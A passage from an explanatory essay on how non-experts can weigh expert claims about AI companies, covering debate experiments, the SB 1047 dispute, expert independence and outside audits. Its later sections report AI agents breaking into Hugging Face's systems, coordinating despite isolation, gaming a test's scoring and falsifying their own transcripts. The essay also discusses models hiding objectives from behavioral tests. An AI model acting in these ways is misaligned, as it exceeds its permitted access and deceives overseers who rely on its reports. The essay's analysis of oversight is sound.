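More recent experiments have used questions closer to those in public disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Two AI debaters argued about each claim, citing sources the researchers supplied. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after the debates, with similar gains in both groups. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges remained overconfident after debates, but less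 so than after hearing one adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, without giving the debaters a hidden text containing the answers. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made little difference. The debate and single-adviser groups started at different levels, so the gap of about nine points between their final scores is probably a better measure of debate's benefit than the 16-point gain.

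| Experiment | Subject | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Unseen stories, with verified quotations | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Unseen stories, with verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19, with cited sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
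| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

These figures give a rough idea of how much to learn from a debate. Suppose a legislator thinks an allegation is 20% likely to be true, then hears a debate that the accuser seems to win. If the legislator's impressions of who won are right 88% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 88 divided by 12, or about 7.3, and the probability rises to 65%. If they are right only 58% of the time, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability rises to 26%. Both estimates assume that the impression comes from the debate and not from what the legislator already believed.

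The judges were somewhat more accurate when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that people made with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from about 61% to 74%. A legislator who is still unsure after hearing both sides should probably not give the debate much weight.

Debate doesn't always make judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues note that it had not done so in earlier experiments with short debates about similar stories. When they tested AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A chatbot asked to read both sides and choose a winner may therefore do worse than it would have without the debate.

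Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found one likely reason for such differences. They had one AI model solve a coding or logic problem, another criticize its answer and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. The criticism helped in three of the five model pairings they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

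Further rebuttals didn't help in that study, whereas some of Michael's judges went wrong by stopping before the rebuttals. The results may differ because the AI judges could see the whole problem and check an objection themselves. Judges who can't see the evidence depend more on the other debater to expose a misleading quotation.

None of this refutes Levy, who worries about polished speakers facing genuine experts who debate badly. The researchers generally matched debaters of similar ability and gave both sides the same information. In a dispute about an AI company, the company may be the only side with the test results, and an honest critic who can't quote them may lose the argument.

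### Which features of an argument to trust

No experiment has compared all the features of an argument that a novice might notice, so the grades below are partly a judgment, based on how easily a novice can check each feature and how easily a speaker who is wrong could imitate it.

| Feature | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives specifics that others can check | High, if someone checks them | False details are easy to expose |
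| Keeps the claim fixed under pressure | Fairly high | A novice can compare the speaker's statements over time |
| Answers the question asked | Medium | Evading a simple question is often revealing |
| Concedes points to the other side | Medium | An important concession weakens the speaker's case |
| Says what would change their mind | Low at first, higher later | The promise is cheap until the evidence arrives |
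| Speaks fluently, confidently or technically | Low | Training and practice can produce all of these |

Specific claims deserve the most weight because they can be checked, like the verified quotations in the debates. Suppose the engineer says that testing stopped on March 9 with 80 of the 120 planned tests undone. If that is false, the company can refute it by producing the logs. "They cut corners" is much harder to refute. But specific claims are worth little if nobody has checked them, and even accurate details may not support the speaker's conclusion.

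Writing a claim down before reading the replies makes it easier to notice if the claim later changes. Suppose the engineer first says that the company skipped its tests, and then, when the company shows that it ran them, says that it skipped the *meaningful* ones. The original claim was false. The new one may be true, but it is harder to check because it is about whether the tests were adequate. Someone who openly withdraws a mistaken claim should not lose credit in the same way, because speakers would then have a reason never to admit an error.

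A yes-or-no question is a good test of whether someone is willing to answer. When Vox asked OpenAI whether it had changed its policy on departing employees' equity, the spokesperson replied without saying whether it had. A journalist can't learn the true answer from an evasion like this, but can learn what to ask next. A full answer is less informative, because a well-briefed spokesperson can answer falsely or leave out something important.

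A concession is more valuable when it gives the other side something to use, as when a company admits "we did not test this model against skilled attackers." A company risks nothing by saying "no system is perfect." Critics can make useful concessions too, as Jacob Coxon did when he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors.

An executive might say the company would delay a release if outside testers defeated its safeguards within a day. Anyone can say this, so at first it is only slightly reassuring. If the testers succeed and the company releases the model anyway, the public has good reason to trust the executive's next assurance much less.

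### What would SB 1047 have done?

The 2024 debate over California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good one to practice on because the two sides disagreed about a public text. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

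The bill's text kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions from June to August alone, so a fair check compares each statement with the version that existed when it was made. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) does this for several of the opponents' claims. It doesn't scrutinize the supporters' claims as closely, and readers should allow for that.

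The version of the bill that critics were criticizing asked developers for "reasonable assurance" of safety and said explicitly that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Critics nonetheless said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech who opposed the bill called "virtually impossible". Anyone who read that sentence in the bill could see that the critics' claim was false.

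A better argument for the critics would have been that nobody knew how much assurance a court would consider reasonable. The legislature later changed the standard to "reasonable care", which courts have been interpreting for centuries. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

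**Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.** Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted this claim. The claim had some basis in the bill's text. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted a clause that required developers to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury". Perjury can lead to years in prison in California.

The quotation was accurate, but it didn't support the conclusion. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, and Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". A developer who failed to predict what a criminal would do with a model would not have committed perjury. Supporters would also have been wrong to say that the bill threatened nobody with prison, since a developer who lied to the state could in principle have been sent there. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, by a sympathetic reader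 of an early version, correctly said that developers could be fined for failing in their duties and would face perjury only for lying on purpose, and conceded that the bill might contain loopholes and might overreach.

Wiener answered the charge directly, and the legislature then replaced the perjury clause with civil liability. The change doesn't show that the critics were right about honest mistakes, because legislators may amend a bill just to end an argument. One opposing piece, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved", especially on criminal liability. But it repeated the claim that the earlier version would have had researchers arrested for publishing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and objected that the fines could bankrupt researchers.

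The same article quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who thought that there was little evidence for the bill and that it would harm open-source development by making developers liable for what others did with their models. Her objections didn't depend on the claim about jail, but a reader who noticed that bad argument could easily have dismissed hers too.

**The "kill switch" would end open-source AI.** Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that once other people had downloaded a model, its developer could not comply with the requirement to be able to shut it down. By then, a June 20 amendment had limited the requirement for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled. But the text also applied the requirement to "a covered model" without that limit.

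Brookings considers it unclear whether Li misrepresented the bill. Her reading was at least a natural one, and the final text settled that dispute by specifying that the kill switch requirement applied only to models "controlled by a developer". The larger dispute about open-source AI remained. Brookings acknowledges that a jury might have decided that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care, which would have made some open-source releases riskier for developers.

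A reader would have learned more by considering each statement separately than by asking only which side was more honest. The claim about guarantees was false, the claim about jail exaggerated a real clause, and the claim about the kill switch pointed to a real flaw in the drafting. When Newsom vetoed the bill, his main objection was that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His veto did not rest on any of the three claims.

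In September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the law at issue in the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, requires them to report serious incidents to the state, and forbids them to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. It does not require outside audits or a kill switch.

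## Count agreement only where it is independent

Each side in the SB 1047 debate had eminent supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on AI, wanted the bill to pass, and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. A legislator who can't settle a question by reading the arguments could count the experts on each side, but this makes sense only if the experts have looked into the question separately. A hundred people who are all repeating one colleague may know no more than that colleague does.

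### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Anyone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by asking the followers, even though they are right exactly as often as he is. Likewise, hearing a rumor from four people doesn't make it more credible if all four just passed on what they had heard.

Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. Suppose an engineer says that a company stopped testing a model early, and a colleague agrees. The ratio for the two statements together is one ratio multiplied by another:

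(chance the engineer says so if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance the colleague then agrees if it is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The colleague affects only the second ratio. A blind follower would agree 100% of the time whether or not the claim was true, so that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of a less devoted follower who would back the engineer 80% of the time either way. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. But if the colleague has seen some of the test logs, and would agree 90% of the time if the claim were true and 45% if it were false, the ratio is 2.

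Suppose the legislator has heard the engineer and thinks the allegation is 50% likely to be true. Agreement from five followers of the 80% kind would leave that probability at 50%. Agreement from one colleague of the better-informed kind would raise it to 67%, and agreement from five would raise it to 97%, provided that each was still twice as likely to agree if the allegation was true as if it was false, whatever the others had said.

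A colleague's agreement with an engineer can be independent in two ways. The colleague may have separate evidence, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event. Or the colleague may listen to the engineer's reasons, look for objections the engineer missed, and agree only after answering them. Experts can therefore talk to each other without making their agreement worthless. Their opinions are conditionally independent if they agree only because each is responding to the truth.

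A few independent reports can outweigh many repetitions of one claim. Suppose thirty company representatives repeat the testing manager's assurance that the safeguards work, while three engineers who ran separate tests say they don't. The thirty representatives count as one source because they all repeat the manager's claim. If that claim has a likelihood ratio of 3 in the company's favor, and each engineer's report has a ratio of 2 against the company, the engineers' ratios multiply to 8, and the evidence favors the engineers by 8 to 3.

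The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could presume experts are independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party. His objection is even stronger for people who work at the same company and attended the same briefing.

### Can followers be evidence?

In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless. Alves and Posselt describe his example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on a forecast, that is some reason to believe it. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, an ability that Coady calls meta-expertise.

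Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and gives climate science as an example. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett offers a way to reconcile the two positions. He imagines a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad always copies Beth blindly, his answer adds nothing to hers. If he copies her only after deciding that she is good at logic, an onlooker can learn from the matching answers that Chad thinks she is good at logic. But an onlooker who already knew what Chad thought of Beth learns nothing more from his answer. Barnett concludes that agreement adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty.

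Goldman's arithmetic still holds. Someone who follows only reliable people is more likely to follow a true claim than a false one, so the ratio is above 1 and that person is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady is right that such followers exist, and that a novice shouldn't ignore people merely because they rely on someone else. But followers may not have decided independently whom to trust. If a hundred people trust an engineer because they read the same flattering profile, their trust should count about once. It is therefore worth asking anyone who endorses an allegation whether they checked it or trust the person who made it, and why they trust that person.

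People's judgments can also be dependent even if they have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. If none of them misapplies the method, they will all give the same answer, and together they are no more likely to be right than any one of them. Similarly, if ten laboratories run the same published test on an AI model, they will all miss anything the test can't detect.

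Coady extends his argument to rumors. He thinks a rumor usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend not to repeat what they find implausible. Alexandra objects that people often find a story plausible because it suits their prejudices, but accepts that some rumors do get more accurate. Researchers have found this in workplaces, where staff care whether a rumor is true, several of them have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. A rumor that has survived for a month among a company's testing staff therefore deserves more weight than the same rumor on social media, where hardly anyone repeating it could have checked it.

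### What a crowd is worth

Most experts are only partly independent of each other. When they give numerical estimates, such as the probability of a catastrophe, we can calculate how much their dependence matters.

Suppose that n people are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If their errors were unrelated, the variance of their average would be one person's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1) × r. Their average is therefore only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent people:

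effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

One hundred estimates with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five independent ones.

| People asked | Effective number if r = 0.05 | If r = 0.2 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1 divided by r, however many people one asks. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise found that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, increasing the crowd from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.2 to the effective number. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the crowd's would add 1, if that person's estimate got enough weight. A committee that has already heard from several machine-learning researchers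 might therefore learn more from an accident investigator than from another machine-learning researcher.

The formula applies to accuracy, not to how often people agree. Two people who are each right five times in six, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will still agree on 72% of yes-or-no questions because both are usually right. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't show that experts are copying each other, but mistakes in the same direction are a warning sign. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Nobody knows how correlated the errors are in AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe, because nobody can measure those errors yet.

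### Hearing one source many times

People often fail to make these distinctions. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, except that all the optimistic ones cited the same expert. A comparison group read only one article on each side.

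Readers who saw four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident in the economy, on a 100-point scale, than the comparison group, while those who saw one optimistic expert four times were 13 points more confident. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the small difference, because readers were fairly good at identifying afterward which experts the articles had cited. The results were similar when student essays replaced the news articles, so readers probably weren't just assuming that journalists had vetted the expert.

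In another experiment, half of the participants said in advance that articles with different sources would be more believable than those with the same source. Among these people, confidence rose by 20 points with four experts and by 14 with one repeated expert. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

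The results changed when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Four students who reported seeing it raised readers' confidence by 23 points, while one student quoted in four articles raised it by only 4. People apparently understand that several articles quoting the same witness still contain only one witness's account.

In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes argued that the illusion arises when people aren't sure whether different sources are independent. Four economists, for example, may well be using the same data. When the researchers emphasized that the sources had separate data, participants gave several sources more weight than one repeated source.

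Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's advice about agreement with the everyday majority rule and suggest that both take independence into account. The experiments suggest that people do this mainly when it is obvious whether sources are independent. If four news stories quote the same engineer about the day testing stopped, readers may well treat them as one report, as people did with the bear. Readers are more likely to be misled by four opinion columns that rely on the same researcher's view of how dangerous a model is.

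Anonymity makes it harder to tell whether sources are independent. Fortune's report that OpenAI had never given its safety team the promised computing power rested on about half a dozen unnamed people. They may each have seen the figures, or some may have heard about them from the others. Journalists can help by explaining how each source knows, which they can often do without identifying the source.

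Matching details can also help. If two engineers who have not spoken to each other both say that testing stopped on March 9, they probably did not both make up the date, because two people guessing a day in March would choose the same one only about 3% of the time. But the match means little if the date was already in the news.

### Colleagues and open letters

Two Anthropic employees publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of the danger than agreement between two independent witnesses would be. People at the same company have probably read many of the same arguments, and some may have joined because they already found those arguments convincing.

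An open letter with hundreds of signatures can have the same problem. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Few of them could have known what he had told the board, so most would probably have signed whether or not he had misled it. The turmoil also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. The letter was therefore very weak evidence about Altman's candor, though it showed clearly that the staff wanted him back.

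People who sign an open letter late can usually see who has already signed. Suppose the first two people sign because their own evidence favors the letter. The third has evidence against it, but reasons that two people are more likely to be right than one, and signs too. Everyone after that is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade, and a letter with a thousand signatures could reflect only two people's evidence. If each person's evidence is misleading 30% of the time, the chance that the first two were both misled is 9%.

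A letter also doesn't reveal how many people declined to sign. They may have disagreed with it, feared their employer or never received it.

Asking what signatories know firsthand is often more useful than counting them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They were in a good position to know this, and Vox had reported on OpenAI's exit agreements a few weeks earlier. But the letter was about AI companies in general, so it can't establish that either company skipped a particular test.

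### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask everyone the same questions in private and count the people who disagree. In one of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. However, the survey gave different respondents different versions of a question about catastrophe.

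| What might cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer was twice as high when the question mentioned losing control. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the answer to that question should not have been higher. The researchers may not have had firm estimates before they read the question. Wording had an even larger effect on timing. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not have an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116.

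About 15% of the people invited to take the survey responded. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If everyone who didn't respond would have given less than 10%, the 38% would fall to about 6% of everyone invited. If they would all have given at least 10%, it would rise to about 91%. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but thousands of responses can't correct for a bias in who chose to respond.

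The survey is also three years old, and AI has progressed so rapidly since then that researchers may well answer differently now. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a more recent but much smaller survey of 111 AI experts. In it, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. This is a central argument in AI safety, so many of these experts may have known little about the arguments for catastrophe.

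A legislator can reasonably conclude that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but would be wrong to treat the average answer as a precise measurement of the danger or as 2,778 independent measurements.

### Who is an expert on what a company did?

Suppose a legislator cites such a survey at a hearing about the company that allegedly stopped testing after a week. The researchers would have given the same answers whether the company had tested for a week or a month, so the survey's likelihood ratio is 1. Similarly, most aviation engineers would agree that a badly maintained aircraft can kill everyone on board, but their agreement isn't evidence that a particular airline skipped an inspection.

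Readers can make the same mistake with open letters. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics can fairly cite it to show that concern about AI is respectable. But the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who were not condemning their own companies by signing.

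Agreement about the danger should still influence what a legislator does. If AI could kill a great many people, a 20% chance that a company is neglecting its safeguards may be enough to justify an investigation. The same chance might not justify investigating a company that makes photo filters. The survey is evidence of how much a failure would matter, but not of whether one occurred.

The experts on what a company did are the people who were there or have seen the records. A junior employee who kept the logs knows more about when the testing stopped than a famous professor who has never worked with the company. For the most part, lawyers and careful readers of the company's safety framework can best judge whether stopping broke a promise. People who have tested similar models, preferably at several organizations and with different methods, can best judge whether a week was long enough.

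The Pew survey that found low confidence in AI companies among AI experts is more relevant to companies' conduct, but it was about companies in general. To learn whether a particular company's testing was poor, researchers would have to name the company, describe what it did, and survey people who know how to test models and don't work for the company or its rivals. Even then, if the respondents had all read the same leaked memo, their agreement about what happened would be no stronger evidence than the memo itself.

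## Use credentials, ratings and outside assessments

People who can't judge an expert can ask somebody who can. Goldman calls people who appraise experts "meta-experts". A medical degree, for example, shows that a school's examiners thought the graduate was competent.

The novice then has to decide whether to trust the examiners. An accreditor may vouch for the school and a ministry for the accreditor, but each new guarantor raises the same question. This does little harm if the chain ends with something a novice can check. For example, someone who doesn't understand surgery can still find out whether a school's graduates lose more patients than other surgeons whose patients were equally ill. The chain can also end with people who would lose money by being wrong. If an insurer charges less to cover buildings that a particular inspector has approved, it has probably found that those buildings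 burn down less often.

### What credentials show in AI safety

Doctors have to pass examinations and can lose their licenses, but AI safety has no real equivalent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that the field set up an accreditation program for people who audit AI companies. They also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", like the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The chain of people checking one another would then end with officials, who may not know much about AI but are accountable to voters.

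For now, non-experts have to make do with degrees, prizes and job titles. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can do research on AI models. It is weaker evidence that they can tell whether a safeguard would stop a terrorist, because that may depend more on knowledge of terrorism. Credentials also can't settle a dispute when both sides have them, as in the debate over SB 1047.

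The most common credential in disputes about AI companies is having worked at one. It shows that people who knew the field chose to hire the speaker, and a novice can often confirm the speaker's team and dates of employment. But the former employer is usually a party to the dispute, and it may now call its critic junior or incompetent. If it promoted the critic twice before the resignation, those promotions deserve more weight than its later criticism, because it had no reason to flatter the critic at the time.

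Organizations earn credentials too. METR's reputation, for example, probably comes partly from leading AI companies letting it examine their models. Companies presumably want competent assessors, but they may also want tactful ones.

### Seven questions about an outside assessment

"Independent experts reviewed our safeguards" could describe a year with full access or an afternoon with some slides. A novice can find out which by asking seven questions, none of which requires technical knowledge:

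- Who chose the assessor, and who paid? Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if they take money from the companies they evaluate.
- What could the assessor see? Someone who can only use the model can't tell whether managers overruled the testing team.
- How long did the assessor have?
- What was out of scope? A company may invite outsiders to examine only the work it is proudest of.
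- Who could edit the text?
- What date does the assessment describe? Companies release new models every few months, and an assessment of the old one may not apply.
- Has anyone checked the fixes? A company can accept every recommendation and carry out none of them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On August 26, 2026, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The three answer most of the seven questions themselves, some in footnotes.

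OpenAI invited the three investigators but did not pay them. It gave them free use of its models for their analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

The extra time changed their findings. On the first visit, they received transcripts of about 280 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task). They warned OpenAI in a later draft that these seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI calculated that the share was about 30%. It then gave them more transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 and the share to a little over 90%. They didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An investigation that stopped after two days would have missed the falsification, though OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since its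 own researchers were still working out what had happened.

The investigators also explain the limits of their work. They could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and had to request any further data. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

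The investigation's scope matters most to anyone judging OpenAI. The investigators and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, nearly all of them about which models were involved, what they did and why. One question, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehavior. This was reasonable to ask, and the answer was largely yes, because many of the tasks were impossible and this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. That answer also shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI. The scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, how far the security damage extended or whether the planned repairs would work. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about how the models behaved, but little about how well OpenAI had guarded against such behavior.

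OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also adjusted the report's emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these concerns affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. Such pressure is awkward to admit, so other assessors may feel it without mentioning it.

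### Comparing the investigation with OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on the same day. The two accounts differ mainly in what they cover.

The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Previous accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also concluded that the agents were trying mostly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

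OpenAI wrote more about its own conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the most damaging passage, in which OpenAI says that a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity on June 27 and that the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

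So the public learned of the missed warning from OpenAI, not from the outsiders, who had no mandate to assess its safeguards. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on the company. But no independent party has said whether the staff's decision was reasonable given what they knew, or whether there were other warnings.

Agreement between the two accounts adds less than it might seem to, because the investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on their work for its own report. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. CrowdStrike may have checked a lot, but a reader would need to ask the same seven questions about its work.

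A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom that federal investigators have after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants more access. It thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

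The headline *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), like much of the coverage, called the outside firms independent. They were independent in that OpenAI neither employed nor paid them, but they were not free to look wherever they liked and publish whatever they found.

### Levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance so readers know how thoroughly an auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels for AI companies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

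| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Sloppy testing; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas examined | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training of models | $1 million or more |
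| 3 (high) | Years; access to everything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI and wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, and might gain if audits became more common. This makes the column of things an audit could miss more credible, because it limits what those organizations can claim.

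Suppose an auditor looks into the engineer's complaint that testing stopped after a week. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says and would probably notice the early stop only if the company's own documents contradicted its policy. At level 2, the auditor would read some of the logs, interview the testing team and try to reproduce some of the results. That would probably show whether testing stopped early, unless somebody had falsified the logs.

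A clean report should reassure people more when the audit was deep. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a legislator thinks it 20% likely that a company is neglecting its tests, and that a careful company would get a clean report 95% of the time. If a shallow audit would miss the neglect 70% of the time, a clean report lowers the probability of neglect only to 16%. If a deeper audit would miss it 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the probability to 5%.

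The Hugging Face investigation was closest to level 1, although it was not an audit. It took only six days, and the investigators had to take OpenAI's word for some important facts, such as that the company had not redacted the transcripts.

### What tests of behavior cannot establish

An auditor can test a model for months and still be unable to answer some questions about it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or would not escape its developer's control. Assessors mostly look for this evidence by testing how the model behaves, but a model that hides an objective during the tests produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

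A perfect deceiver would pass the tests as often as an honest model, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing is no evidence of honesty. A less capable deceiver would sometimes be caught. If this happened in 30% of assessments, a pass would be mildly reassuring. Nobody knows the true figure, and it may be falling as models get better at recognizing tests.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability. A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can, but failing to write one is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have asked in the right way.

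As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose giving assessors access to a model's internal workings. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of its deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Independent assessors rarely have the access this requires. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that methods for interpreting models are not yet mature enough to solve the problem alone.

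A novice can apply their argument by reading an assessor's conclusion closely. Tests can support the claim "We found no sign of hidden objectives", but no number of tests can support the claim "The model has no hidden objectives".

### The AI Safety Index

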